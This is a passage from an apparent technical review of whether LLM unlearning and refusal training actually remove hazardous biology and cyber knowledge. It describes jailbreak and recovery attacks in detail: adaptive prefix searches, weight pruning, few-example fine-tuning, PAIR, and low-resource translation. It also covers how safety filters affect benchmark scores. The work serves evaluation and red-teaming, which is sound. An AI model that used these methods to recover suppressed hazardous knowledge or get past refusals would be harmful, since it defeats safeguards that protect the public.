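The floor also affects the recovered share. For Gemma, a score of 30.2% gives a recovered share of (30.2 − 25)/(58 − 25), or about 16%, even though no dangerous knowledge has survived. That 16% is the share of the questions that are harmless, 20 out of 128. A small recovery in a cybersecurity re-test could therefore consist entirely of facts about everyday commands.

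The cybersecurity questions are also a poor match for the text that researchers use for unlearning. A keyword check in *SHRED* found matches for 46.1% of the cybersecurity answers and 92.9% of the biology answers. Much of the difference is probably because the biology texts include the papers behind the questions, whereas researchers picked the GitHub passages for cybersecurity by keyword, as *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes. Easley and Farquhar found that many of the GitHub documents were copies of web pages with at most three useful sentences.

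Even the 46.1% is too high as a measure of shared knowledge. *SHRED* examines five of the matches and finds that only one is genuine. In the other four, the text just happens to contain the same word. One of those four questions asks for the output of a short program, which requires careful reasoning more than factual knowledge. *SHRED* estimates from this that the answers to 10% to 15% of the cybersecurity questions can be learned from the texts, although a fifth of 46.1% is only about 9%. Five examples are far too few to support either number.

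The *SHRED* method lowered Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity score by only about three to five points. The paper uses the mismatch to explain this, arguing that RMU lowers the score more because it disrupts the model's reasoning about the whole field. This explanation is convenient for a paper whose method did badly on the test, but it fits the evidence that RMU's effect depends on the subject rather than on particular facts.

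### Removing the guessable questions or the options

One remedy is to remove unsuitable questions from the test. To measure written recall, Sondej and Yang started from a subset of WMDP without duplicates or questions about skills. They kept only questions with answers shorter than 60 characters, because longer answers consisted mostly of harmless words, and dropped those with answers such as "all of the above". That left 189 biology and 298 cybersecurity questions.

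O'Brien and colleagues made two new versions of the biology questions for *Deep Ignorance* (2025), their study of models trained on filtered data. The first leaves out questions that models can answer through shortcuts, without the relevant knowledge. The second removes the options from the prompt. The evaluator then compares the probabilities the model assigns to the four answer texts as replies to the question.

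The second version needs no human or AI grader, and the model can't compare the options with one another. It is still easier than an open question, because the right answer only has to be more probable than three wrong ones. A model might therefore pass this test but never write the right answer when asked an open question.

### Interpreting a gap between the formats

An unlearned model that does well with options but badly when it has to write may still have the knowledge but be unable to express it or refuse to. An evaluator should first check whether the options give away the answers by showing them to the model without the question. If it still picks the right ones, its multiple-choice score is weak evidence of knowledge. Harmless open questions show whether the model can still write at all, and its replies show whether it refused.

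If the option score holds up after these checks, the low written score is a sign of suppression. Easley and Farquhar argue that a model with high multiple-choice accuracy has not lost the knowledge, even if it can no longer put it into words. Sondej and Yang consider recognition much less harmful than recall. That seems right for a user with no candidate answers, but someone who already has a few could use such a model to choose between them.

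A model that writes correct answers but scores low on multiple choice gives stronger evidence that knowledge remains than one with the opposite gap, because a model will rarely write a specific correct answer by luck. Its low score must then come from the multiple-choice format. Training may have made the right letter improbable, or the model may choose the same letter every time. Easley and Farquhar point out that if a low multiple-choice score were enough to show unlearning, teaching a model to answer A to everything would count.

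Comparing raw scores across formats can mislead, because guessing earns 25% on four-option questions and almost nothing on written ones. For example, an original model might score 65% with options and 40% in writing, and an unlearned version 35% and 20%. The unlearned model's raw score is higher with options, but it keeps only 10 of the original's 40 points above chance there, or 25%, compared with half of the original's written score. In this example, the multiple-choice test reveals less of the remaining knowledge than the written test does.

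## Do jailbreak prompts work on unlearned models as they do on models trained to refuse?

A jailbreak prompt wraps a question in text meant to make a model answer what it was trained to withhold. Such prompts often get past refusals, but the methods developed for refusal-trained models mostly fail on unlearned ones. However, prompts designed to defeat a particular unlearning method have recovered about as much from unlearned models as from a model trained to refuse. Unlearning had attracted AI developers because, unlike refusal training, it was supposed to leave no knowledge for a prompt to extract, as Li and colleagues argued when they released WMDP.

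Li and colleagues tested their claim with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an automated search for jailbreak text. They slightly altered one biology question and one cybersecurity question so that Yi-34B, a larger open model, refused to answer. The search got the original Yi-34B to answer within 50 steps. The model treated with RMU still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on a high-end chip.

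Two questions are weak evidence, and the search probably had the wrong target. GCG searches for text that makes a model begin its reply in a chosen way, usually by agreeing to help. This suits a model trained to refuse questions it could answer, but RMU distorts the model's activations, and an agreeable opening doesn't undo that. When Łucki and colleagues gave the RMU version of Zephyr-7B the beginning of a correct reply, it still couldn't continue sensibly.

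### One model, three treatments

Łucki and colleagues made the most direct comparison of unlearning with refusal training. They used three versions of Zephyr-7B: the published RMU model, one they unlearned with NPO, and one they trained to refuse with DPO. For each, they ran an automated search for a single piece of text that would bring back correct answers when placed before any biology question. They took the option letter each model rated most probable as its answer.

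| Treatment | Standard questions | With the added text | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 53.9% | 12% → 73% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 46.0% | 11% → 53% |
| Refusal training (DPO) | 27.9% | 49.0% | 7% → 61% |

The original model scored 64.4%. The refusal-trained model scored between the two unlearned ones, so unlearning gave no consistent protection against this attack. On the cybersecurity questions, the original model scored only 42.6%, and the other three reached between 35% and 37%.

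The order of the three methods is less certain than the overall result. The team adjusted the search specifically for RMU, which may partly explain why RMU's score rose the most. Each score is also a lower limit, since a better search might recover more. Some of the added texts worked only when the question included chat formatting marks, and one gave 51.4% with those marks and 31.2% without them.

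The search needs the model's weights and used the original model as a guide. A user of a company's chatbot has neither. RMU's inventors had assumed that attackers would have no access to the weights, so this test is harsher than their own. Łucki and colleagues defend it because unlearning is supposed to remove knowledge from the weights. They consider unlearning to have failed if anyone can recover substantial accuracy, either without changing the weights or by training the model on data largely unrelated to the hazardous subject.

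### Correct letters without a conversation

Recovering correct answers from the RMU model often did not restore normal conversation. The team compared 24 added texts, using the original model to score how natural the RMU model's replies were. Among the texts that recovered fewer answers, those that produced more natural replies also tended to produce higher accuracy. But the texts that recovered the most correct answer letters did not always produce the most natural replies, and some replies remained unreadable.

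It was fairly easy to find text that made the RMU model answer a hazard question fluently, but the answers were often confident and wrong. An evaluator who judges a jailbreak by whether the model complies would count these answers as successes. That evaluator would also miss a model that ranks the right option first but writes nonsense.

The 53.9% therefore shows that much of the knowledge survived, not that an attacker could get it in a usable form.

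### Detecting the subject

Łucki and colleagues conclude that unlearning, like refusal training, mostly hides knowledge. In their account, both methods train a model to detect hazardous subjects and avoid answering. RMU fills the activations with noise, while refusal training makes the model decline. The stored answer remains, so the model can still give it when it fails to detect that a question is hazardous.

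When asked how to protect oneself from bacteria, the RMU model began with sensible advice about washing hands, then misspelled "sanitizer" and broke down into repeated fragments. In another test, the activations for every token after the first hazardous-sounding word fragment became nearly alike, while those before it stayed distinct. Inserting stray characters throughout a question hardly changed accuracy, but altering the words that set off this distortion nearly closed the accuracy gap with the original model.

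The evidence for refusal training is more indirect. One early version, trained to refuse only in chat format, scored 28.7% on the biology questions in that format and 46.8% without it. The questions tested the same facts both times, so the refusal must have depended partly on the format. The final version, trained to refuse biology questions, also scored 28.6% on chemistry, compared with 45.8% for the original model in the tests by Li and colleagues. Forgetting biology wouldn't lower the chemistry score that much. The drop could be explained by refusal spreading to chemistry, though some of it may be general damage, since the model's MMLU score fell by about nine points.

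Another study supports the same conclusion. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) added 100 biology and 100 cybersecurity questions to WMDP. GPT-5.2 wrote them to be safe but expert-level and close to the hazardous material. On the biology questions, the original Zephyr-7B scored 98% and the RMU version scored 47%, although the RMU version's MMLU score had dropped by only one point. If RMU had deleted only hazardous facts, the model would still have answered these questions as well as before.

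The ELM version of Zephyr-7B also behaved as if it were detecting the subject. It got 26.6% of the WMDP biology questions right when asked directly, and 39.7% when other hazard questions and their answers were placed first. With the safe expert-level questions as examples, it got 47%, and with ordinary school and college biology questions, it got 55.8%. Its score rose as the examples moved away from the hazardous subject. If the examples had worked by teaching the model something, those closest to the test should have helped most.

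### Do the differences between the methods fit this account?

Łucki and colleagues also found differences between the three treatments. The table gives their biology scores under other kinds of test.

| Test | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer read from the best layer | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| A few critical weights removed | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Further training on 5 hazardous examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
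| Further training on 10 harmless examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

For the first row, the team converted the activations at each layer into probabilities for the four option letters, to check whether the answer was present before the final output. The original model's answers became readable at layer 19 of 32. The refusal-trained model's answers were partly readable (the paper's text gives 56%, higher than the figure in its table). In the RMU model, accuracy was close to chance at every layer.

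RMU's noise may stop the answer from forming without removing the knowledge, although its result alone looks like real removal. RMU alters layers 5 to 7, well before the answer would normally become readable, and the model recovered fully when the team removed the average change in its activations. Making this correction at layer 7 alone brought it back to 56.7%, while correcting a single layer of the NPO or refusal-trained model gave at most about 38%. The difference seems to arise because RMU's interference is concentrated in one place, while whatever suppressed the other models' answers was spread across many layers.

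Removing weights gave a similar result. The team identified and deleted weights that mattered for hazardous text but not for general knowledge. These made up 0.9% of the weights in the RMU model, 2.0% in the NPO model and 2.4% in the refusal-trained model. Every score rose by at least ten points. Deleting weights can't add facts, so the deleted weights must have been suppressing correct answers.

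Training on ten harmless examples can't have taught the models the answers, yet it returned the RMU model almost to its original score on hazard questions and undid most of the refusal training in the other model. Each model's MMLU score fell by less than two points.

NPO fits the account least well, since it resisted most of these attacks better than the other two. But further training on 1,000 harmless examples fully restored the biology scores of all three models, which is evidence against real removal. The examples were multiple-choice questions on general biology, so they may have taught some of the tested material, but hardly all of it. NPO probably made the answers harder to retrieve than the other methods did, without erasing them, while somewhat reducing the model's general knowledge.

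The July 2026 survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* repeats the conclusion that unlearning is no more robust than refusal training. That conclusion is fair for RMU, but the evidence that it applies to NPO comes from one implementation in one small model.

### Fixed and adapted prompts

A fixed jailbreak is one that an evaluator takes unchanged from earlier work, usually on models trained to refuse. Łucki and colleagues first tried simple ones: paraphrases, translations into less common languages, harmful examples in the prompt and changes to the chat format. These had little effect on the model unlearned with RMU, so an evaluation that used only these jailbreaks would have passed it.

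Diamant and colleagues tested five unlearning methods against both kinds of attack. The fixed attacks were two existing ones that work through conversation and need no access to the weights. The adapted attack was the search developed by Łucki and colleagues. One of the unlearning methods, OrthoGrad, adjusts each unlearning step to interfere less with harmless knowledge. The table gives scores on the WMDP biology questions.

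| Model and method | Standard questions | Better of two fixed methods | Adapted search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 25.0% | 25.7% | 28.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, ELM | 33.2% | 25.9% | 49.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, NPO | 29.5% | 25.3% | 54.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, SimNPO | 26.1% | 24.7% | 60.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, OrthoGrad | 27.4% | 24.7% | 62.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 31.7% | 30.9% | 36.4% |
| Zephyr-7B, ELM | 26.6% | 54.1% | 49.3% |
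| Zephyr-7B, NPO | 25.3% | 27.2% | 51.7% |
| Zephyr-7B, SimNPO | 45.6% | 33.5% | 41.4% |
| Zephyr-7B, OrthoGrad | 30.7% | 29.6% | 47.4% |

The original models scored 69.1% (Llama) and 65.9% (Zephyr). On Llama, the fixed methods recovered nothing from SimNPO or OrthoGrad, while the adapted search recovered most of the original model's knowledge. A fixed method clearly succeeded only against ELM on Zephyr, where Hindi filler text had also worked in experiments by Jang and colleagues.

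Some of the fixed methods' failures are weak evidence of what the models know, because the long prompts may have broken the models. SimNPO on Llama scored exactly 24.67% under both methods. The same score recurred in Pan and Wang's experiments and probably comes from a model choosing the same letter every time. OrthoGrad scored 24.74%, which is one more correct answer out of 1,273.

RMU held up best in this study, and Diamant and colleagues take its low scores as a sign of robust erasure. The Zephyr evidence contradicts this, because Łucki and colleagues had already recovered 53.9% from the same published RMU model. The answers were still in the model, but the new search failed to find text that brought them out. The two searches may have differed in length, settings or luck. On Llama, RMU resisted the search but badly damaged the model, lowering its MMLU score from 60.1% to 40.2%.

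So failing to find a working jailbreak prompt is weak evidence of forgetting, even when the search was adapted to unlearning. This matters for new methods, which tend to pass the jailbreak tests in their own papers. NSRU, for instance, withstood three kinds of jailbreak prompt chosen by its developers. *JPU* (2026) presents a defence that uses unlearning and trains on prompts from five jailbreak methods. The defence resisted existing attacks better than earlier defences in nearly every test, but the tests used general harmful requests rather than hazard questions. An attacker who knew how the defence worked could look for prompts unlike those in its training.

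*RepSelect* (2026) tests its own unlearning method and five others on WMDP biology with an attack that trains the model further. The attack recovered little of the unlearned knowledge with any of the methods. Although *RepSelect* calls the attack adaptive, it was weaker than ordinary further training in every case, so the result is weak evidence of how the methods would hold up against a determined attacker.

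### Adapting prompts without the weights

An attacker can also adapt prompts by trial and error, using only the model's outputs. In *REBEL*, Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026) had a second language model write many prompts for each question, score the results, and rewrite the most promising prompts over up to five rounds. They tested 100 WMDP biology questions on treated versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Two of the treatments trained the model to say that it doesn't know, and another, UNDIAL, trained it to match its own predictions, altered to make the unwanted answers less probable.

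| Treatment | Standard questions | 1,000 tries without refinement | Adapted prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know", ordinary training | 32% | 66% | 93% |
| UNDIAL | 26% | 51% | 85% |
| "I don't know", preference training | 28% | 58% | 69% |
| NPO | 25% | 44% | 60% |
| SimNPO | 22% | 26% | 33% |
| GradDiff | 21% | 24% | 31% |

Jailbreak prompts drew more answers from models trained with the two "I don't know" methods, which resemble refusal training, than from models trained with NPO, SimNPO or GradDiff. This somewhat supports the idea that unlearned models can be harder to jailbreak than models trained to refuse, though UNDIAL doesn't fit the pattern.

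The high scores can't be compared with a chance level of 25%, because a question counted as recovered if any of up to 4,220 prompts worked. The model writing the prompts also had the correct answer and the target model's probability for each option, so its prompts could steer a model with no knowledge towards the right letter or include a hint. The low scores for SimNPO and GradDiff show that the procedure doesn't succeed with every model, but those two may have been too damaged to respond to any prompt.

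Diamant and colleagues tried a similar method, in which one model writes and refines jailbreak prompts for another, but dropped it because the prompts kept hinting at the answers. They could catch prompts that stated an answer outright, but not subtler hints. An evaluator could measure the effect by giving the same prompts to a model that never learned the material. If its score rises too, the prompts are supplying some of the answers.

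### Adversarial questions about invented authors

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues also reported high recovery rates in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (August 2026), but for fictional facts rather than hazardous ones. They taught Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct about TOFU's invented authors, had it unlearn two of them, and asked 40 questions about those two with eight kinds of adversarial prompt, ranging from role-play to false claims of authority. Another model rewrote the prompts that failed. The team tested NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO, which trains a model to prefer a plausible false answer to the true one. The table gives the share of replies that an automated judge counted as revealing the answer.

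| Kind of prompt | NPO | SimNPO | AltPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly plain question | 77.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 82.5% |
| Multiple choice | 47.5% | 50.0% | 45.0% | 70.0% |
| Average of all eight kinds | 72.8% | 74.7% | 75.3% | 84.3% |

The unprotected model scored 87.5%, so unlearning seems to have achieved very little. Yet the four unlearned models had scored between 0.77 and 0.999 out of 1 on a standard measure of how closely a model resembles one that never saw the facts.

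The adversarial wording explains little of the jailbreaks' success. Nearly plain questions did about as well as the average jailbreak, so either the models still answered when simply asked, or the judge was too lenient. A person who checked ten replies agreed with the judge on seven. Of the other three, the judge had accepted two plausible but wrong answers and missed one correct one. Ten hand-picked replies aren't enough to estimate the judge's error rate. Testing a model that had never learned about the authors would have shown how often the judge mistakes made-up answers for remembered facts, but Gupta and colleagues report no such test.

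Some facts clearly survived unlearning. The AltPO model named the literary prize that one author had supposedly won, in the exact words of the reference answer, which it could hardly have guessed. The paper's main example, the same author's birthplace, is weak evidence because the model could have inferred the country from his surname.

The same four models appeared to reveal almost nothing when Gupta and colleagues translated the plain questions into seven other languages, with only 33 of 1,116 replies counted as leaks. But the team scored these replies by how many words they shared with the reference answer, instead of using the judge. If the reference answers stayed in English, correct replies in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese, the three languages with no recorded leaks, would have scored close to zero.

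## How much of a refusing model's accuracy does a jailbreak prompt recover?

A jailbreak prompt may get a model to answer but also make its answers less accurate. Łucki and colleagues' refusal-trained Zephyr-7B scored 49.0% on the biology questions with a jailbreak prompt, while the original model scored 64.4% without one. The 15-point gap could come from knowledge that the training destroyed, answers that it still suppressed, or mistakes that the prompt caused. If the prompt caused mistakes, the re-test understates what the model knows.

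*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of whether jailbreak prompts make a model's answers worse. The team applied 37 jailbreak methods to two sets of questions where refusals could not affect the result: forbidden requests put to Dolphin, a model trained to drop its safety training, and 171 harmless MMLU questions put to GPT-4o. In both cases, the methods that most often got past other models' refusals tended to lower answer quality. The team also had people rate 1,361 replies from 0 to 1 for how far the jailbreak had succeeded. Compared with those ratings, counting every reply that wasn't a refusal as a full success overrated the replies by 0.48 on average.

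In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy is lost when a jailbreak prompt gets a refusing model to answer hazard questions. They made models refuse subjects that the models had previously answered freely, then tested them on 1,000 WMDP biology questions and 1,000 school mathematics problems. Each original model's accuracy showed how much a perfect jailbreak would recover.

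The researchers made Llama 3.1 models refuse in two ways: a standing instruction not to answer questions on the subject, which the jailbreak prompts could not alter, and refusal training, which used nearly 10,000 examples for biology. On the mathematics problems, the 70-billion-parameter model refused more than 99% of the time with the instruction and 95.5% of the time after the training. The researchers also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They reworded mathematics problems to give them criminal or violent themes until the model's own safety training made it refuse.

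The researchers then tried to undo the refusals with eight kinds of jailbreak. One was further training, which changes the model's weights. The others used prompts, and included translation into Chinese, Serbian and Swahili.

### The formula and a worked case

Nikolić and colleagues separate how often a jailbreak gets an answer from how good the answers are. Their success rate is the answer rate $r$ under the jailbreak, and their measure of quality is the accuracy when answered, $a$. The jailbreak tax $T$ compares $a$ with the original model's accuracy, $A$:

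$$T = \frac{A - a}{A}.$$

The paper defines the jailbreak tax as the share of the model's original accuracy that is lost in its jailbroken answers. One passage describes success on WMDP as giving the correct letter, but then $a$, the accuracy among successful answers, would always be 100%, so every usable answer must have been counted as a success.

The original 70-billion-parameter model got 79.2% of the biology questions right. Suppose an invented jailbreak gets it to answer 800 of the 1,000 questions, 480 of them correctly. The success rate is 80%, the accuracy when answered is 60%, and the tax is

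$$T = \frac{79.2 - 60}{79.2} \approx 24\%.$$

An evaluator who counted the 200 unanswered questions as wrong would report a score of 48%, although the model is capable of 79.2%. Part of that gap comes from remaining refusals and part from worse answers. More persistent prompting might reduce the refusals, but it could also make the answers worse.

The jailbreak tax does not correct for guessing, so the same figure means different things on four-choice questions and on mathematics problems that ask for a number.

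| Llama 3.1 model | Original, WMDP biology | Original, school mathematics | Tax on WMDP if the model only guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 69.5% | 82.1% | 64% |
| 70 billion | 79.2% | 93.9% | 68% |
| 405 billion | 82.8% | 95.1% | 70% |

A tax of 68% on WMDP would therefore mean that the 70-billion-parameter model's answers were no better than guesses, while the same tax on the mathematics problems would mean that it solved about 30% of those it answered. In the invented case, the model lost 24% of its accuracy but 35% of its accuracy above chance, so the recovered share, calculated only from the questions it answered, would be 65%.

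### Results on hazard questions

On the WMDP questions, the loss of accuracy varied greatly from one jailbreak to another. When a standing instruction made the 70-billion-parameter model refuse, adding a contrary instruction restored its answers with no loss of accuracy. Further training and many-shot prompting, which uses very long prompts, preserved most of its accuracy. An automated method called PAIR got answers about as often as further training did, but the answers were much less accurate.

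These recoveries show that the refusal training did not destroy knowledge, because no prompt could have brought the accuracy back if it had. Results on other subjects support this. An 8-billion-parameter model trained to refuse biology solved 87.0% of easy competition mathematics problems, compared with 88.5% before the training. The prompts themselves must have caused most of the loss.

The low jailbreak tax measured for many-shot prompting may be an underestimate. The method got answers to fewer than 200 of the 1,000 biology questions, and those may have been the easier ones.

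A high success rate didn't predict a low tax. For the largest model on WMDP, the tax rose slightly with the success rate, and the prompts that most often got an answer, including PAIR, tended to have the highest tax. An evaluator who picks the prompt with the fewest refusals may therefore badly underestimate the model's knowledge.

### Results on mathematics

The largest losses were all in mathematics. PAIR cut the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the school problems by 91%, from 93.9% to about 8% of those it answered. Nikolić and colleagues report a maximum loss of 92% across all the tests.

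Some of this could come from damaged questions, because PAIR and a related method, TAP, can change the wording around a problem, and a problem that loses a number has no right answer. To limit this, the team ran TAP and one version of PAIR with an instruction not to change the question itself.

The model could also make ordinary reasoning mistakes. In one example, it wrote a detailed solution to a word problem about a smuggler's pay, but split the deliveries wrongly between pay rates and got 7 kilograms instead of 20. It had solved a harmless version of the same problem correctly.

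The model did not consistently lose more accuracy on harder problems. On the most difficult competition problems, it lost more than 80% of its accuracy under PAIR and more than 40% under both translation and TAP, but PAIR and TAP reduced accuracy most on the school problems. Claude 3.5 Haiku lost much less, at most 26% of its accuracy under any jailbreak, and PAIR and TAP got it to answer more than 99% of the reworded problems. This was the only test in the study that relied on a company's own safety training, and it used no hazard questions.

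### Translation as a jailbreak

A model trained to refuse may not recognise a forbidden request once it is translated, but translation may also make the model worse at answering.

Translating a harmful request is now rarely enough to make a commercial model answer it. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, put harmful requests to seven commercial models in English, Afrikaans, Swahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. When they sent a single message, only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, with 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Swahili. In 2023, GPT-3.5 had given harmful answers to 83.5% of such requests in Swahili. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) found similarly low rates across ten languages when no other jailbreak was used. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to between 3% and 8% of requests,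 and Claude Sonnet 4 to between 1.5% and 6%.

The refusals of small open models are much easier to bypass. In *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B refused all 100 harmful requests in English but only 7% in Somali. The refusal rate of Gemma-2-9B, the most consistent of the four models tested, fell from 100% to 60%.

But a model that doesn't refuse questions in Somali may still be unable to give useful answers. In Skow and colleagues' study, a smaller Llama model scored at chance on a Somali reading test, and it would probably do no better on Somali hazard questions, even if it didn't refuse them. Marx and Dunaiski found that the language of a single message affected how often the models gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies, but had no clear effect on how often they gave harmful ones.

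In longer conversations, the models gave fewer harmful answers in isiXhosa and isiZulu than in English. Marx and Dunaiski attribute this to poor machine translation. As evidence, they show that native speakers who corrected the text and adapted to the replies got harmful answers more often than the automated prompts did, by about 12 points in both languages. But the rate also rose by 15 points in English, where there was nothing to translate, so much of the increase probably came from having a person steer the conversation.

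Combining translation with another jailbreak can lower the quality of the answers further. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) tested adversarial prompts and separately analyzed the replies that weren't refusals. Those replies had an average harmfulness score of 73 out of 100 in English and 51 in other languages for Llama-3.1-8B, and 73 and 55 for Qwen2.5-7B. Mistranslation is an unlikely cause, because a judge found that 99.7% of the translated prompts kept their intent. The paper attributes the gap to models following long role-play instructions less competently outside English. Some of the gap may also come from a length limit, which cut off more replies in languages whose scripts need more tokens.

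A low score on translated hazard questions could therefore come from refusals, weak language skills or a drop in accuracy caused by an added prompt. Testing the original model on the same translated questions, as in the re-tests of unlearned models, measures the effect of language, but it doesn't isolate the drop caused by the prompt unless the original model gets the prompt too.

### Do stronger models lose less?

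Nikolić and colleagues found no sign that larger models lose less accuracy when jailbroken, as the 405-billion-parameter Llama lost about as much as the smaller ones. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later study from Anthropic, found the opposite. Zhu, Wang and colleagues applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models on five multiple-choice tests: the WMDP biology questions, GPQA Diamond (a set of very hard science questions), and tests on virology, laboratory protocols and gene cloning. They ran Opus 4.6, the strongest model, both at its ordinary setting and at maximum effort, which lets it reason at length before it answers.

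The table gives accuracy without a jailbreak and average accuracy with one. The losses are relative to accuracy without a jailbreak, and the last column averages them over the five tests.

| Model | WMDP biology | Loss | GPQA Diamond | Loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 82.2% → 55.1% | 33.0% | 64.6% → 39.1% | 39.5% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 85.5% → 73.8% | 13.7% | 70.2% → 51.4% | 26.8% | 24.3% |
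| Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% → 77.8% | 10.0% | 74.2% → 56.6% | 23.7% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 88.5% → 82.4% | 6.9% | 83.3% → 68.5% | 17.8% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 88.7% → 83.5% | 5.9% | 85.9% → 70.9% | 17.5% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum effort | 89.9% → 87.8% | 2.3% | 92.4% → 87.3% | 5.5% | 7.7% |

The decline is steady, and on WMDP the strongest model lost almost nothing. Most of its remaining average loss came from the gene-cloning test, where its accuracy fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. On the other four tests, it lost only 3.5% on average. The cloning scores are all multiples of one thirty-third, so that test probably had 33 questions. With that few, a single answer would change the score by three points.

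The conflict with the earlier study may be smaller than it seems. The 28 jailbreaks did not include PAIR and TAP, which lowered accuracy so much in the earlier study. Many of the 28 made the question hard to read, and in transcripts from three of the models, Zhu and colleagues found that the weaker ones often couldn't make out the question at all. Stronger models are better at reading such questions, but that may not help them with a prompt that distracts the model or changes the question.

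The studies also measured accuracy differently. Zhu and colleagues counted correct answers as a share of all questions, so a refusal or an unreadable reply would lower the accuracy, whereas the jailbreak tax leaves those questions out. They also tried ten ways of asking the questions for each combination of jailbreak, test and model, and reported the best score. No single way was best for more than a fifth of the jailbreaks, and using only one would have lowered most jailbreaks' scores by several points.

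### Recall and reasoning

Averaged over all models, the loss was 12.0% on WMDP biology and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond. Without Haiku 4.5, which did badly on both, the averages would be 7.7% and 18.3%.

Zhu and colleagues think that models lose more accuracy on questions that require more reasoning. To measure how much reasoning a test requires, they compared each model's accuracy when it answered immediately with its best accuracy when it could reason first. Reasoning added about 1 point on WMDP but 25 on GPQA Diamond. For Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in its ordinary setting, the ranking of tests by this gap closely matched their ranking by accuracy lost. The match was weaker for Sonnet 4 and for Opus 4.6 at maximum effort, and there was no clear match for Haiku 4.5.

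Five tests are too few to establish the pattern, and they differ in subject and length. The Llama results fit it only partly, since accuracy fell more on mathematics than on biology but did not fall more on harder mathematics than on easy mathematics. Still, a prompt that causes an error once in ten steps will ruin many long solutions but few one-step answers.

This distinction matters when an evaluator wants to judge how much practical help a model could give. In a preliminary test, a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 (one trained to follow instructions but not to refuse) carried out open-ended biology tasks as an agent. Nine jailbreaks lowered its score by an average of 40%. A prompt that lowers a model's WMDP score by two points could lower its score on a long task by much more, so a poor result on that task would be weak evidence that the model lacks the underlying facts.

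### Allowing for the tax in a re-test

When a strong model answers simple recall questions, the accuracy lost to a jailbreak prompt is usually too small to explain a very low score. Even Haiku 4.5 still averaged 55.1% on WMDP when jailbroken. If such a model answers nearly every question under several different prompts and still scores about 25%, something other than the jailbreak is probably causing the low score. With a small model or a single prompt, the jailbreak could explain much more of the low score.

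An evaluator can measure a prompt's cost by adding it to harmless questions that the model answers without any jailbreak. Suppose a prompt lowers accuracy on harmless four-choice questions from 80% to 58%. The model has kept 33 of its 55 points above chance, or 60%. If it scores 43% on the hazard questions with the same prompt, a rough estimate of its score without the cost is

$$25\% + \frac{43\% - 25\%}{0.60} = 55\%.$$

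This assumes that the prompt impairs the model's ability equally on both sets of questions. The harmless questions should therefore need about as much reasoning as the hazard questions and have the same format. There should also be enough of them to estimate accuracy precisely. An accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about 3 points with 171 questions, the number Souly and colleagues used, and 1.3 points with 1,000.

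The correction can't help when the hazard score is at chance, because there is nothing to scale up. If the prompt also lowers the score on harmless questions to chance, the re-test is uninformative and the evaluator needs another prompt. Trying several prompts, including short ones, is therefore useful, because in Zhu and colleagues' tests, jailbreaks that added more text tended to cause a larger loss. As with rewrites, the final score should come from held-out questions.

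Harmless questions are an imperfect stand-in for dangerous ones. Zhu and colleagues assume that the losses they measured also occur on harmful requests, and they expect other companies' models to behave like Claude, but they tested neither. Because their questions were harmless, they also couldn't check whether a model that stops refusing a dangerous question still gives a worse answer than it could. Nikolić and colleagues came closer to the real case by testing Llama models on questions they had made the models refuse. But they produced those refusals with one instruction or a short round of training on one subject, and a company's safety training is much broader.

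## How are low scores checked in models behind safety filters?

Commercial chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI have filters that can block a hazard question before the model answers it. When this happens, the score depends partly on the filter and on how the evaluator counts blocked questions. An evaluator can re-test the public product with its filter in place, or try to get access to a version without the safeguards.

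Claude Fable 5 shows how much a filter can change a score. Anthropic released it in June 2026 alongside Claude Mythos 5, and the company's report on its tests of the two models, the *System Card* (2026), says they have the same weights. Only vetted partners could use Mythos 5. Fable 5 was for general use, so Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that looked for questions on cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and a few other subjects. In Anthropic's apps, an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged questions. Customers using the API, through which other programs send questions, got a refusal unless they had turned on the same fallback.

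### Scores that mix two models

Vals AI, a company that tests models, used the API with the fallback turned on. Its *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports a score of 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that when Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure, the score fell to 55.56% and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th.

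The higher figure includes answers from Opus 4.8, and the lower one counts questions Fable 5 never got to answer as wrong, so neither measures what Fable 5 knows. But together they give a rough estimate of its accuracy on the questions it did answer. Opus 4.8 correctly answered 37.6% of the test in its place, which is the gap between the two figures, so Fable 5 itself answered at most 62.4%. It got 55.56% of the whole test right, which is at least 89% of what it answered. Those questions probably included most of the physics, so even this estimate reveals little about its knowledge of biology.

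Mythos 5's score of 94.1% is a better guide, because the model has the same weights and Anthropic tested it without the filters. The mixed score of 93.18% is close to this only because Opus 4.8 also scores very high on GPQA Diamond.

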